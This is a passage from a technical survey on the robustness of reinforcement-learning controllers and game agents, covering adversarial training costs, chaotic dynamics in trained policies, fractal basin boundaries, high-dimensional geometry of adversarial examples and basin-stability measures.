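The paper does not report training a new attacker against the finished controller, so the 95.7 percent figure shows only that the robot learned to cope with the kind of attack it had practiced against. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it practiced against and still lost to later ones. The hardware results are more informative about ordinary use because they don't depend on an attacker, but they don't measure the worst case either.

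In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, a two-legged robot trained with an adversary succeeded 73 percent of the time under the strongest random changes to its commands, compared with 12 percent without adversarial training.

### The cost in ordinary performance

In other experiments, adversarial training greatly reduced ordinary performance. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained policies on four simulated bodies, with and without an adversary that slightly altered what the policy observed. They tested each policy under six kinds of attack. The table gives average returns (total reward per run).

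| Body | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training lowered the return in runs without an attack by 32 to 72 percent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If each run has either no attack or the worst attack throughout, adversarial training raises the average return only when at least 44 percent of runs are attacked for Ant, and 74 percent for HalfCheetah. An engineer might still accept a lower average return if a fall does more damage than the drop in return reflects.

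Li and colleagues argue that the two goals don't have to conflict. If the allowed sensor errors never change which action is best, some policy is both optimal without attacks and robust to them. They say training fails to find this policy because the strongest adversary creates many places where no small change to the policy helps, so learning gets stuck at policies that are robust but perform poorly. Their method varies the adversary's strength during training, and in simulation it improved returns both with and without attacks.

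Their condition is strong, however. If a small error makes the edge of a step look like flat ground, the best action changes, and the robot may have to give up some speed to be safe. The argument also covers only errors in what a policy observes, not forces on the robot's body.

Training for robustness doesn't always reduce undisturbed performance this much. Pinto and colleagues' policies lost almost no performance without disturbances. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports better results both with and without attacks on the agent's actions. In the G1 study, training on constant attacks made the robot worse at undisturbed walking, while training on selective attacks made it better, so the loss depends at least partly on how the adversary behaves.

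### Keeping the task solvable

The approach of Schott and colleagues is to limit each attack by how much reward it leaves within reach. Let Q(s, a) be the highest return that any controller could get after taking action a in state s. An attack preserves a share α of the reward if

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_free − Q_worst),

where Q_free is the value without an attack and Q_worst the value under the strongest allowed one. If the best controller could earn 100 points undisturbed and 20 in the worst case, an attack with α = 0.5 must leave at least 60 points attainable. The definition refers to a controller that has adapted to the attack. The attack may therefore ruin the current controller's performance, provided that a better one could cope.

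The share α also determines how cautious the robot becomes. Suppose the robot can now take a detour worth 8 points normally and 6 in the worst case, while crossing the bridge is still worth 10 and −10. If attacks use their full allowance and α is 0.7, crossing averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points and the detour averages 7.4, so the robot takes the detour. Without a detour, the robot crosses, because staying put is worth 0. The unlimited adversary would have kept the robot off the bridge in both cases.

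For large problems, Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the return for each attack strength and use its predictions to choose a strength in each state. In simulation, policies trained with intermediate values of α withstood a wide range of attack strengths without losing ordinary performance, and did better than policies trained on attacks of fixed or randomly chosen strength. But the network's predictions of what is still achievable can be wrong, so in practice the task is not guaranteed to remain solvable.

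*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states robustness as a constraint and adjusts the constraint's weight as the policy learns, much as Long and colleagues adjusted λ.

### Comparing defenses

Any ranking of these methods depends on how hard the testers look for attacks. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested six defenses against errors in sensor readings, using 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA alternate between training the agent and an adversary, as Pinto and colleagues did. The other four, including the team's own method, Advis, add a robustness term to ordinary training. Advis estimates worst-case returns from ordinary training runs. Each cell gives the return without an attack, followed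 by the return against the strongest attacker.

| Defense | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

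Advis has the highest worst-case return on all three bodies but never the highest ordinary return. WocaR-RL has the highest ordinary return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and the lowest worst-case return on both. The two alternating methods are not especially robust on most of these tasks, even though they train directly against an adversary.

The attacker settings that most damaged one defense were seldom the most damaging to another. A small, fixed set of attackers can therefore make a defense look much safer than it is. Averages are also misleading, since an agent with catastrophic failures had the highest mean return over all attackers. Andam and colleagues also used these attackers to choose the final settings for each defense, so even their worst-case results may be optimistic.

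Some defenses filter a policy's sensor readings while it runs, without changing the policy. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defense in two simulated tasks. In a lunar landing task, the most effective attack cut one agent's score to 59 percent of normal, averaged over a range of attack strengths. Averaging the last three readings raised the score to 75 percent. A detector that replaced suspicious readings with older ones lowered the score to below zero.

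In a highway driving task, the same attacks did not harm an agent trained with the same algorithm, but the averaging filter cut that agent's score to about 54 percent of normal, and the detector cut it to about 16 percent. The attacks were also designed against the policy without its filter, so the improvement in the landing task is weak evidence that the filter protects against an attacker who knows about it.

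## Simulated controllers whose motion changes after one small displacement

A trained controller can behave quite differently after one tiny change that nobody chose for its harm, unlike the repeated, deliberately timed attacks in the previous sections. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a trained policy on a simulated two-legged walker, changing only the starting angle of the torso, by up to 0.0005 degrees either way. The runs diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed noticeably. Neither the simulator nor the policy had any randomness, so the displacement alone caused the difference.

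### How fast a small gap grows

The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If two runs start a distance d₀ apart and are dₜ apart after t steps, it is

λ = (1/t) ln(dₜ / d₀),

in the limit of a very small initial gap and a very long run. A negative λ means that the two runs converge, so the system forgets the displacement. A positive λ means that the gap grows exponentially while it is small.

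Suppose the gap between two trajectories grows exponentially at a rate λ of 0.1 per step. A gap of one millionth then reaches one after ln(1,000,000) / 0.1 ≈ 138 steps. Measuring the starting state ten times as accurately delays this by only 23 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses 1/λ, here 10 steps, as a rough horizon for useful prediction. Growth has to slow once the gap is as wide as the region the motion covers.

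A system whose state is described by 18 numbers has 18 such exponents, one for each independent direction in which a small cloud of starting states can stretch or shrink. Their sum is the growth rate of the cloud's volume. Young and Pugeault call a system chaotic if the largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative. The cloud then stretches in some direction while its volume shrinks, as happens when trajectories keep separating inside a bounded region. This test is a useful guide, but it doesn't prove that a system is chaotic. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, note that a system with an unstable balance point can have a positive exponent without being chaotic.

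### Seven tasks and three learning algorithms

Young and Pugeault used seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems. Three of the tasks have a state of only four numbers. They are moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four have a state of 18 numbers and require a walker to stand, walk or run, or a two-legged "cheetah" to run.

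For each task, they trained three policies with each of three algorithms. SAC and TD3 learn from stored experience, while Dreamer V3 also learns a model of the environment and trains in it. They then displaced the state by 0.0001 along each dimension and tracked the gaps between the original and displaced paths for 1,000 steps, shrinking the gaps every 10 steps to keep them small. They averaged the results over 20 starting states.

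A controller that never acted had an exponent of zero on every task, so the bodies do not amplify small displacements when left alone. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simple tasks, where the reward favors holding the system in one place. Dreamer V3 had positive exponents on those tasks, and all three algorithms had positive exponents on the walker and cheetah tasks.

When calculated for the rewards along a run, the exponent was negative for the simple tasks and positive for the other four. On the walking task, displacements of different sizes in a single direction led to very different total rewards, although the policy did well on average. Young and Pugeault argue that an attacker could exploit this by repeatedly nudging the walker toward its worst runs, but they did not train such an attacker.

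They also describe total reward as a fractal function of the starting state, meaning that it stays jagged at every magnification. Wang, Herbert and Gao proved a related result for the value V(s), the discounted total over an endless run. If λ exceeds −ln γ, where γ is the discount factor, the strongest general guarantee is

|V(s′) − V(s)| ≤ C |s′ − s|^(−ln γ / λ).

Young and Pugeault trained with γ = 0.99, so the threshold is about 0.01. For Dreamer V3's walking policies, with λ = 0.161, the bound scales as the displacement to the power 0.062. Making the displacement ten times smaller therefore lowers the bound by only 13 percent. Actual rewards may vary more smoothly than this bound requires. Wang, Herbert and Gao also show that the total reward over a finite run is smooth if the dynamics are differentiable, so under that condition the total over 1,000 steps cannot be strictly fractal. But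 the smoothness might appear only at a magnification of around 10⁷⁰, which is too fine to be useful to an engineer.

### Training for predictable motion

To reduce the exponent, Young and Pugeault changed how Dreamer V3 trains its policy. The learned model contains some randomness, so repeated predictions from the same state differ. They generated three predicted futures, measured how much these varied at each step, and added the variance to the training loss. This trains the policy to earn reward while keeping its future easy to predict. This table compares policies trained with and without this regularization.

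| Task | λ, ordinary | λ, regularized | Reward, ordinary | Reward, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

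The exponent fell on six tasks but became negative on only one. Young and Pugeault then added random noise to every observation on all the tasks except the point mass. On the six tasks with noise, the regularized policies did better than the ordinary ones on four and about the same on the other two.

However, changes in the exponent do not predict which tasks improved. Performance under noise improved on the swing-up task, where the exponent rose, and barely changed on the standing task, where the exponent fell by 61 percent. With only three policies per task, chance may explain some of this. The regularization might also help with noise in some way other than by lowering the exponent.

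Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, tried a more direct method that works on finished policies. They suspected that chaos arises because the reward leaves parts of the state free. The reward for humanoid walking, for instance, depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed. They therefore ran a trained policy from 128 starting states, kept the run with the highest reward as a reference, and trained the policy further to follow it. At each step, the new reward is

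1 / ((κd)² + 1),

where d is the distance between the robot's next observation and the point that follows the nearest one on the reference run. They set κ so that the reward drops from 1 to 0.15 at a distance of one.

This reduced the exponent of SAC policies by a factor of 8 to 56 on six walker and humanoid tasks. On humanoid walking it fell from 0.192 to 0.0034, while the reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940. At that exponent, a displacement of 0.0001 would grow to only about 0.003 over 1,000 steps. The exponents of PPO policies fell by a factor of only about three at most, and rose slightly on walker walking.

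A low exponent also doesn't mean that a controller performs well. The PPO humanoid scored 28 out of a possible 1,000 for walking and had an exponent of 0.012. The SAC humanoid walked well, and its exponent was 16 times as large.

Young and Pugeault report that the original SAC humanoid often fell because of its unstable motion. They show a run in which it fell while the retrained humanoid, starting from the same position, stayed upright. This suggests that chaos sometimes leads to failure, although the extra training could have prevented falls in other ways. They report interquartile means, which discard the best and worst quarters of the results and so are a poor guide to rare falls. They did not train an adversary against the retrained policies. They warn that a robot may converge poorly if it starts far from the states in which they recorded the reference run.

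Young's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (2026), covers both methods and describes the regularization as an adjustable trade-off between performance and predictability. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that regularization should make exploration during training steadier and less random, rather than make the dynamics predictable.

### Irregular motion on the way to the goal

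A gait can be unpredictable in detail while the robot stays upright. Two runs may differ in which foot is forward at step 500 and still both count as successful walking. Similarly, when Dreamer V3 balanced a pole, its exponent was positive, so nearby runs separated, but they kept circling within a region of high reward, and the policy scored 979 out of 1,000. This is chaos within the target set, and the exponent does not measure how far away the basin's boundary is.

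A passive dynamic walker is a pair of legs that walks down a gentle slope with no motor or controller. *Fractal mechanism of basin of attraction in passive dynamic walking* describes its basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which it keeps walking, as very small and thin, with a complicated, fractal-like shape. In the simplest model of such a walker, the basin has a smooth boundary on slopes below about 0.43 degrees. Between about 0.43 and 0.86 degrees, the boundary is fractal, even though the walker still settles into a perfectly regular gait. On somewhat steeper slopes, the gait itself becomes chaotic, but the walker keeps walking. The regularity of a gait is therefore a poor guide to which starting states lead to it.

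### Boundaries that stay intricate under magnification

Under enough magnification, a smooth boundary between success and failure looks like a straight line, while a fractal boundary shows ever finer strips of both outcomes. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. Some are connected, and others are broken into separate pieces. In either case, the system may follow fixed rules and still have an outcome that nobody can reliably predict from a measured starting state. Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán (2009), in *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*, call this final state sensitivity.

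The uncertainty exponent measures how severe the problem is. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) introduced it by considering how many starting states have an uncertain outcome when the measurement error is ε. If f(ε) is the share of states close enough to the boundary for an error of that size to change the result, then for small errors

f(ε) ∝ ε^α, with α = D − d,

where D is the dimension of the state space and d is the dimension of the boundary. A smooth boundary in an 18-dimensional space has dimension 17, so α is 1. If the boundary is so intricate that its dimension is 17.9, α is 0.1.

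With α = 0.1, cutting measurement error tenfold reduces the share of uncertain states by only about 21 percent, since 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79. The table assumes that 10 percent of starting states are uncertain before the cut.

| α | Uncertain share after a tenfold cut in error | Cut in error needed to halve the share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smooth boundary) | 1% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 7.9% | 1,024 times |

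A positive Lyapunov exponent does not imply a small α. Wang, Herbert and Gao use a one-dimensional example in which each step multiplies the state by a number greater than one, then clips the result to between −1 and 1. With a multiplier of 1.105, the Lyapunov exponent at zero is about 0.1. If 1 represents an upright robot and −1 a fallen one, the robot ends upright from every positive start and falls from every negative one. Tiny differences around zero decide the outcome, but α is 1 because the boundary is a single point.

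### Whether anyone has measured one for a trained policy

Nobody appears to have published an uncertainty exponent for the basin boundary of a trained policy. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024) is instead about the boundary between training settings, such as learning rates, that work and those that make training diverge. The fractal rewards described by Young and Pugeault are more relevant, but a reward can vary wildly even among runs that all stay upright.

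In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) mapped how strongly trained policies separate nearby starting states over a fixed number of steps, and where the runs end up. They found no significant competing attractors for a pendulum or for a car that has to rock its way out of a valley. For a lunar lander, they found two large regions that drew runs into loops away from the landing pad. They mapped only a two-dimensional slice of the lander's eight-dimensional state space, with all velocities set to zero, and did not measure the dimension of any boundary.

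Guarantees based on separation rates can be very weak. All the mapped runs of their pendulum converged on the upright position, but the method could certify only that displacements below 0.00000003 would stay under 0.05 for 20 steps. The certificate applies the fastest separation rate found anywhere in the region to every state in it, which is far too pessimistic for most states.

*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimated the basins of controllers for a pendulum on a cart from 80,979 simulated starting states. A controller trained on a model of the laboratory equipment had a much larger basin than one trained on a simplified model. These samples are unsuitable for estimating α because the search placed them around states that had already succeeded.

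A suitable measurement would not need a full map of the basin:

1. Freeze the policy, remove its randomness, and define failure precisely, for example as the torso dropping below a certain height.
2. Choose random starting states from a region that contains both outcomes.
3. Run each one twice, the second time with the state displaced by ε in a random direction, and count the pairs in which only one run fails.
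4. Repeat with smaller and smaller ε, and plot the share of such pairs against ε on logarithmic scales. The slope is α.

A slope that stays well below 1 over several powers of ten would be good evidence of a fractal boundary. Suppose displacements of 0.01 change the outcome in 10 percent of pairs. At a displacement of 0.000001, the outcome would change in about one pair in 100,000 if the boundary were smooth, but in about 4 percent of pairs if it were fractal with α = 0.1. Testing ten thousand pairs would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

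The runs have to be long enough for the smallest displacements to grow to a noticeable size. At λ = 0.1, a gap of one millionth needs about 138 steps, so a test that stopped after 100 steps could make a fractal boundary look smooth. The displacements also have to be well above the computer's rounding error, because otherwise the test would measure rounding effects instead of the robot's motion.

Testing one region is also not enough. Grebogi, Kostelich and colleagues (1986) found systems whose boundary is fractal in some places and smooth in others, with the two kinds sometimes interwoven at arbitrarily fine scales. The usual methods divide the state space into a fine grid, so testing many regions takes far more computation as the number of dimensions grows. *From Basins to safe sets* (Valle, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2026) reports that neural networks can estimate a boundary's fractal dimension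 from a picture of the basin with errors of around 0.01. That would be accurate enough to detect an α of 0.1, but a picture shows only a two-dimensional slice. Testing random pairs avoids the grid and works in all 18 dimensions at once.

Clear evidence of a fractal boundary would not show that training caused it, since the passive walker has a fractal boundary without any policy. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the measurement on the same body with a hand-designed controller.

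## Why rare failures can lie close to normal operation

Failures can lie close to normal operation even when the basin's boundary is smooth. The boundary in the hundred-push model was flat, and a well-timed series of modest pushes still crossed it. Geometry explains why this is common when a disturbance consists of many numbers, but it explains the failures of robots better than those of Go programs.

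### Errors that 20 million tests missed

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses a test case simple enough to analyze exactly. Every point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network is trained to classify points by sphere. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points.

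Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving a point along its own sphere in the direction that most increased the network's loss. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, much closer than the nearest two of 10,000 random points, which were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how this can happen. It computes the sum

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

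where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation, and it assigns the point to the outer sphere if the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors only if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned 500 such values. With one million training points, 325 of the 500 values were outside the range, but 20 million random tests again found no errors. A random point has a little of its length along every axis, so values that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can move the point toward the axes with the worst values. If one α is 1.2, a point on the inner sphere that lies entirely along that axis gives a sum of 1.2, and the network puts it on the wrong sphere.

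Gilmer and colleagues also started this network with parameter values that produced no errors and continued training it. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Failures that random sampling almost never produces barely change this average, just as they barely change a robot's expected reward.

The number of dimensions also affected how close the errors were. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors in the trained networks. The average distance to an error was about 0.7 with 100 dimensions and 0.18 with 500.

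### How close the nearest failure must be

A theorem about random noise makes this more general. Suppose every component of an input receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy inputs fails, where p is less than one half. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which bounds the median distance d from a noisy input to the nearest failure:

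d ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.1 percent it is −3.1, so at least half of all noisy inputs are within 3.1σ of a failure. The noise itself is much longer, with a typical length of σ√n in n dimensions, or 10σ for n = 100.

| Share of noisy inputs that fail | Bound on median distance to a failure | Bound relative to typical noise, 100 dimensions | Same, 10,000 dimensions |
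|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3σ | 23% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 3.1σ | 31% | 3.1% |
| 1 in a million | 4.8σ | 48% | 4.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0σ | 60% | 6.0% |

Reducing the failure rate from 0.1 percent to one in a billion makes failures a million times rarer but less than doubles the distance that the bound allows.

The bound is an example of concentration of measure. Noise of length 10σ is spread over 100 directions, so only about σ of it points in any particular one. Only 0.1 percent of noisy inputs therefore cross a flat boundary 3.1σ away, even though that distance is less than a third of the noise's length. If the failures have any other shape but the same total probability, the median distance to them is no larger than with a flat boundary. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar result for points on a sphere, whatever the shape of the boundary.

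The hundred-push robot is an example of the best case. If its pushes were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100 N, it would fall about once in a billion runs. In the table, that failure rate corresponds to a nearest fatal sequence at 6σ, or 600 N, which is also the length of the matched sequence, √(100 × 60²) = 600.

The theorem holds for any network, provided that the noise is Gaussian and of equal size in every component, the failure rate under that noise is above zero, and the attacker can spread a change over all the components. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a line of theories that likewise depend on ordinary errors and concentrated data.

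The bound is also about noisy inputs, and an undisturbed input can be much farther from failure. For example, suppose a robot falls only if the total length of its 100 pushes exceeds 12.2σ. Random pushes would make it fall in about 0.1 percent of runs. A typical noisy run has a length of about 10σ, so it is only a little over 2σ from a fall, within the theorem's limit of 3.1σ. But an undisturbed run is 12.2σ from a fall, farther than typical noise reaches. A low failure rate in noise therefore implies a nearby failure for the undisturbed robot only if the boundary between safe and failing inputs is roughly flat.

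Ford and colleagues tested whether image classifiers' nearest errors are about as far away as a flat boundary would be. For each test image, they found the amount of noise that caused errors 1 percent of the time, calculated the distance to a flat boundary, and searched for the nearest error. Most of the errors were about as far away as calculated. In one example, a network mistook 0.1 percent of noisy copies of a panda picture for a poodle. The noise had a length of about 31, but a flat boundary would be only 0.246 from the original picture, and the search found the same mistake at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, so the flat boundary is only an approximation.

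Handwritten digits are an exception. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covers 1 percent of the digit images and lies an average of 6.59 away from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry allows much more robustness than this network had, so its weakness must come from what it learned. Ford and colleagues also describe a network for the same digits that adversarial training made more robust to small attacks but no better at handling noise.

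### From images to robots and Go

The theorem can apply to a robot because it holds no matter how the input leads to success or failure. The input can be the entire list of pushes in a run, and the output can be whether the robot falls. Ten seconds of walking at 50 control steps per second, with two force components per step, gives a list of 1,000 numbers. If Gaussian pushes cause a fall in 0.1 percent of runs, at least half of the runs are within 3.1σ of a fall. A change of 3.1σ, spread evenly over the list, alters each number by about a tenth of σ.

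The experiment on ANYmal's blind controller doesn't satisfy these conditions, so the geometry makes the adversary's success unsurprising but did not guarantee it. The controller's 1,000 trials without a fall give only an upper limit on its failure rate, while the bound requires a lower limit. Most of the tests also held each push for two seconds or longer, so a ten-second run involved only about ten numbers. Noise in ten dimensions is weak evidence of how the controller handles forces that change at every step.

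The bound doesn't carry over to Go, because nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a board and there is no natural distance between two games. Similar theorems exist for long lists of independent random choices, where distance is the number of choices that differ, but each move in a game depends on the earlier ones. The ring-building adversary also plays hundreds of moves that a good player would avoid, so its games are not small changes to ordinary ones. Small edits to the board did change KataGo's evaluation when they completed a ring, but those positions were already far from normal play.

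Similarly, in the humanoid games, an opponent's state when lying on the floor is far from its state when standing, even though all the numbers that describe it are within their normal limits. Like the attacks on spheres, these adversaries found failures that random search would almost never find, but the failures were not close to ordinary games.

### Basin volume and the smallest fatal shock

The theorem links how often a system fails under noise to how far away the nearest failure is. Researchers who study power grids and ecosystems measure these two quantities separately, as basin stability and the smallest fatal disturbance.

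Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, introduced basin stability because the usual stability test measures only how quickly a system recovers from a tiny disturbance. Their simplest example is a model of the Amazon rainforest. Above a critical amount of tree cover, the forest grows at a rate r and dies at a rate x, and it settles at a cover of 1 − x/r. Below the critical amount, it dies out. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at 0.8. If drought raises the critical cover from 0.3 to 0.7, the loss needed to destroy the forest falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The forest still recovers from tiny losses at a rate of 0.8, so the usual test detects no change.

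Basin stability is easy to estimate. If a share S of T random starts return, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/T), which is below 0.023 for 500 starts in any number of dimensions. Menck and colleagues reached the same conclusions about the oscillator networks they studied when they drew the starts from a different region. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* found that the method still gives meaningful results when the basin boundary is fractal.

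*Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks* (Halekotte and Feudel, 2020) instead seeks the smallest sudden change of state that pushes the system out of the basin. The search starts with random shocks and keeps the smallest fatal one. Holding the size fixed, it turns the shock toward the direction that takes the system furthest from its normal state after a set time. It then reduces the size slightly and repeats both steps until it can find no smaller fatal shock. The result depends on where the search starts, so Halekotte and Feudel run it many times.

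They applied the search to 59 networks of plants and pollinators and to a 120-node model of Britain's power grid. In the grid, the smallest fatal shock it found targets seven nodes in the far north that are connected to the rest by a single line. Five of the seven consume power and two generate it, so the line is heavily loaded even in normal operation. The shock slows the nodes at the northern end and speeds up others further away, until the line exceeds its capacity. Repeated searches found other weak points, most of them also at the end of a single connection. Like the adversaries trained against KataGo, the search shows where a weakness is. It also shares their limitation, since it may have missed a smaller fatal shock.

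These two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. *The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) gives exact results for a ring of n oscillators, each of which adjusts its phase toward those of its two neighbors. The oscillators can settle in step, or in a twisted pattern where each is slightly ahead of the last and the phase makes q full turns around the ring. For large n, the share of random starts that lead to a pattern with q turns is about √(6/(πn)) · e^(−6q²/n). The smallest push that moves the oscillators out of that pattern's basin has length (π/√2)(1 − 2|q|/n) radians. The table applies these formulas to three cases.

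| Oscillators | Pattern | Random starts that reach it | Smallest fatal push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | In step | 14% | 2.22 |
| 100 | Five turns | 3% | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | In step | 1.4% | 2.22 |

The five-turn pattern in the small ring is safer than the in-step pattern in the large one by basin stability, but a smaller push can destroy it. As the ring grows from 100 to 10,000 oscillators, the in-step pattern's basin stability falls by nine tenths, while the smallest push that can destroy it stays the same size.

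That push moves two neighbors a quarter-turn each in opposite directions and doesn't move the other oscillators. A push in a random direction is spread over the whole ring. Groisman estimates that it must be about 52 radians long to leave the basin of the in-step pattern in the large ring, 23 times as long as the worst push. Groisman proves these results for an idealized type of coupling, and we don't yet know which of the results on distance hold for the standard type.

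Most of such a basin's volume lies far from the pattern, in long thin branches that *Basins with tentacles* (Zhang and Strogatz, 2021) compares to the arms of an octopus. Starting a system from random states across the space therefore tests mostly these branches and is a poor test of how the system responds to small pushes near normal operation.

A state with a tiny basin can also withstand small disturbances. Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti (2026), in *Rare but stable*, studied a model of moving oscillators with many organized patterns that none of a million random starts reached. When they started the system in one of these patterns and gave every coordinate a small random kick, the pattern survived up to a definite kick size. They tested only random kicks, so a smaller, deliberately chosen kick might break a pattern.

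For trained agents, tests with random pushes estimate something like basin stability, while a successful attack gives an upper limit on the smallest fatal disturbance. A robot that passes more random tests than another may therefore still be easier to attack.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Inputs unlike those in training may also help explain several of the failures, but unfamiliarity alone is not enough to cause one. KataGo had seen few large rings, and the humanoid runner had presumably never met an opponent lying on the ground. However, the random opponent disturbed the victims' networks almost as much as the adversary did, and it hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass.

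Failures can also occur on familiar kinds of input. Gilmer and colleagues kept every attacked point on its original sphere, where all points were equally likely to appear in training, so the errors they found were no more unusual than any other point. In Go, the shape behind the gift attack is fairly common in ordinary games, although the moves usually come in a different order.

Training removes errors from situations that come up often, so most of the remaining errors are in situations that come up rarely. Suppose an agent beats a million familiar opponents and loses to 10 out of 10,000 unfamiliar ones. Every failure involves an unfamiliar opponent, but unfamiliar opponents win only 0.1 percent of the time. Training an opponent to beat the agent finds those 10 rare winners. Gleave and colleagues rewarded their adversaries only for winning, so the odd postures must have been a by-product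 of the search for wins.

When an input has many dimensions, a search for a harmful change can have a much larger effect than a random change of the same size. Suppose a small change δ to the input raises the score a policy gives to a bad action by w·δ, where w is a fixed list of n numbers. If δ has length L and a random direction, the score typically changes by L‖w‖/√n and is as likely to fall as to rise. A search that finds the direction of w raises the score by L‖w‖, which is √n times as much. That is a factor of 10 in 100 dimensions and 100 in 10,000.

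Real policies are not linear over large changes in input, and an attacker may not know w. Still, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found that optimized changes to the input were about ten times as effective as random noise against policies trained by reinforcement learning.

A shortage of relevant training data helps explain why an agent makes errors at all. The simple sphere network, for example, learned 325 wrong values from a million points and none from unlimited data. Geometry explains why those errors may be close to almost everything the agent gets right when inputs can change continuously in many small ways.

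### Whether a contest has a basin

"Basin of attraction" is arguably the wrong term for a game. A ball in a valley gets one push and then rolls according to fixed laws, but the dynamics of a game aren't fixed, because an opponent acts at every turn and chooses each move in response to the last. The same position may lead to a win against one opponent and a loss against another, so it is unclear which basin it belongs to.

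Freezing the victim largely answers the objection. Once its policy is fixed, we can ask from which positions some opponent could force it to lose. For a victim that always plays the same move in the same position, and a game that always ends in a win or a loss, we could in principle find them as follows:

1. Mark every final position that the victim has lost.
2. Mark every position where the opponent is to move and can reach a marked position.
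3. Mark every position where the victim is to move and its policy leads to a marked position.
4. Repeat the last two steps until there is nothing left to mark.

No opponent can force the victim out of the set of unmarked positions, and since every game ends, the victim wins from all of them. Control theorists call such a set robustly invariant. If the closed-loop system starts inside the set, it stays there under every sequence of allowed disturbances, even those chosen in response to what the system does. For a robot, the condition is staying upright forever instead of winning.

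This set differs from both the ordinary basin and the viability kernel:

| Set | Controller | Later disturbances | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin of attraction | Fixed | None | Reaches the target |
| Viability kernel | Best possible | None | Can avoid failure forever |
| Robustly invariant set | Fixed | Any allowed | Never leaves the set |

Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, also ask whether a system stays within a region of acceptable states, because it can pass through unacceptable ones on its way back to its attractor. They define survivability as the probability that a system starting from a random state stays in the region. Robust invariance instead requires the system to stay there under the worst disturbance.

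Programs like KataGo also make some random choices, so an opponent may not be able to force a loss every time. We can instead give each position s a worst-case chance of winning,

w(s) = the lowest probability, over all opponents, that the victim wins from s.

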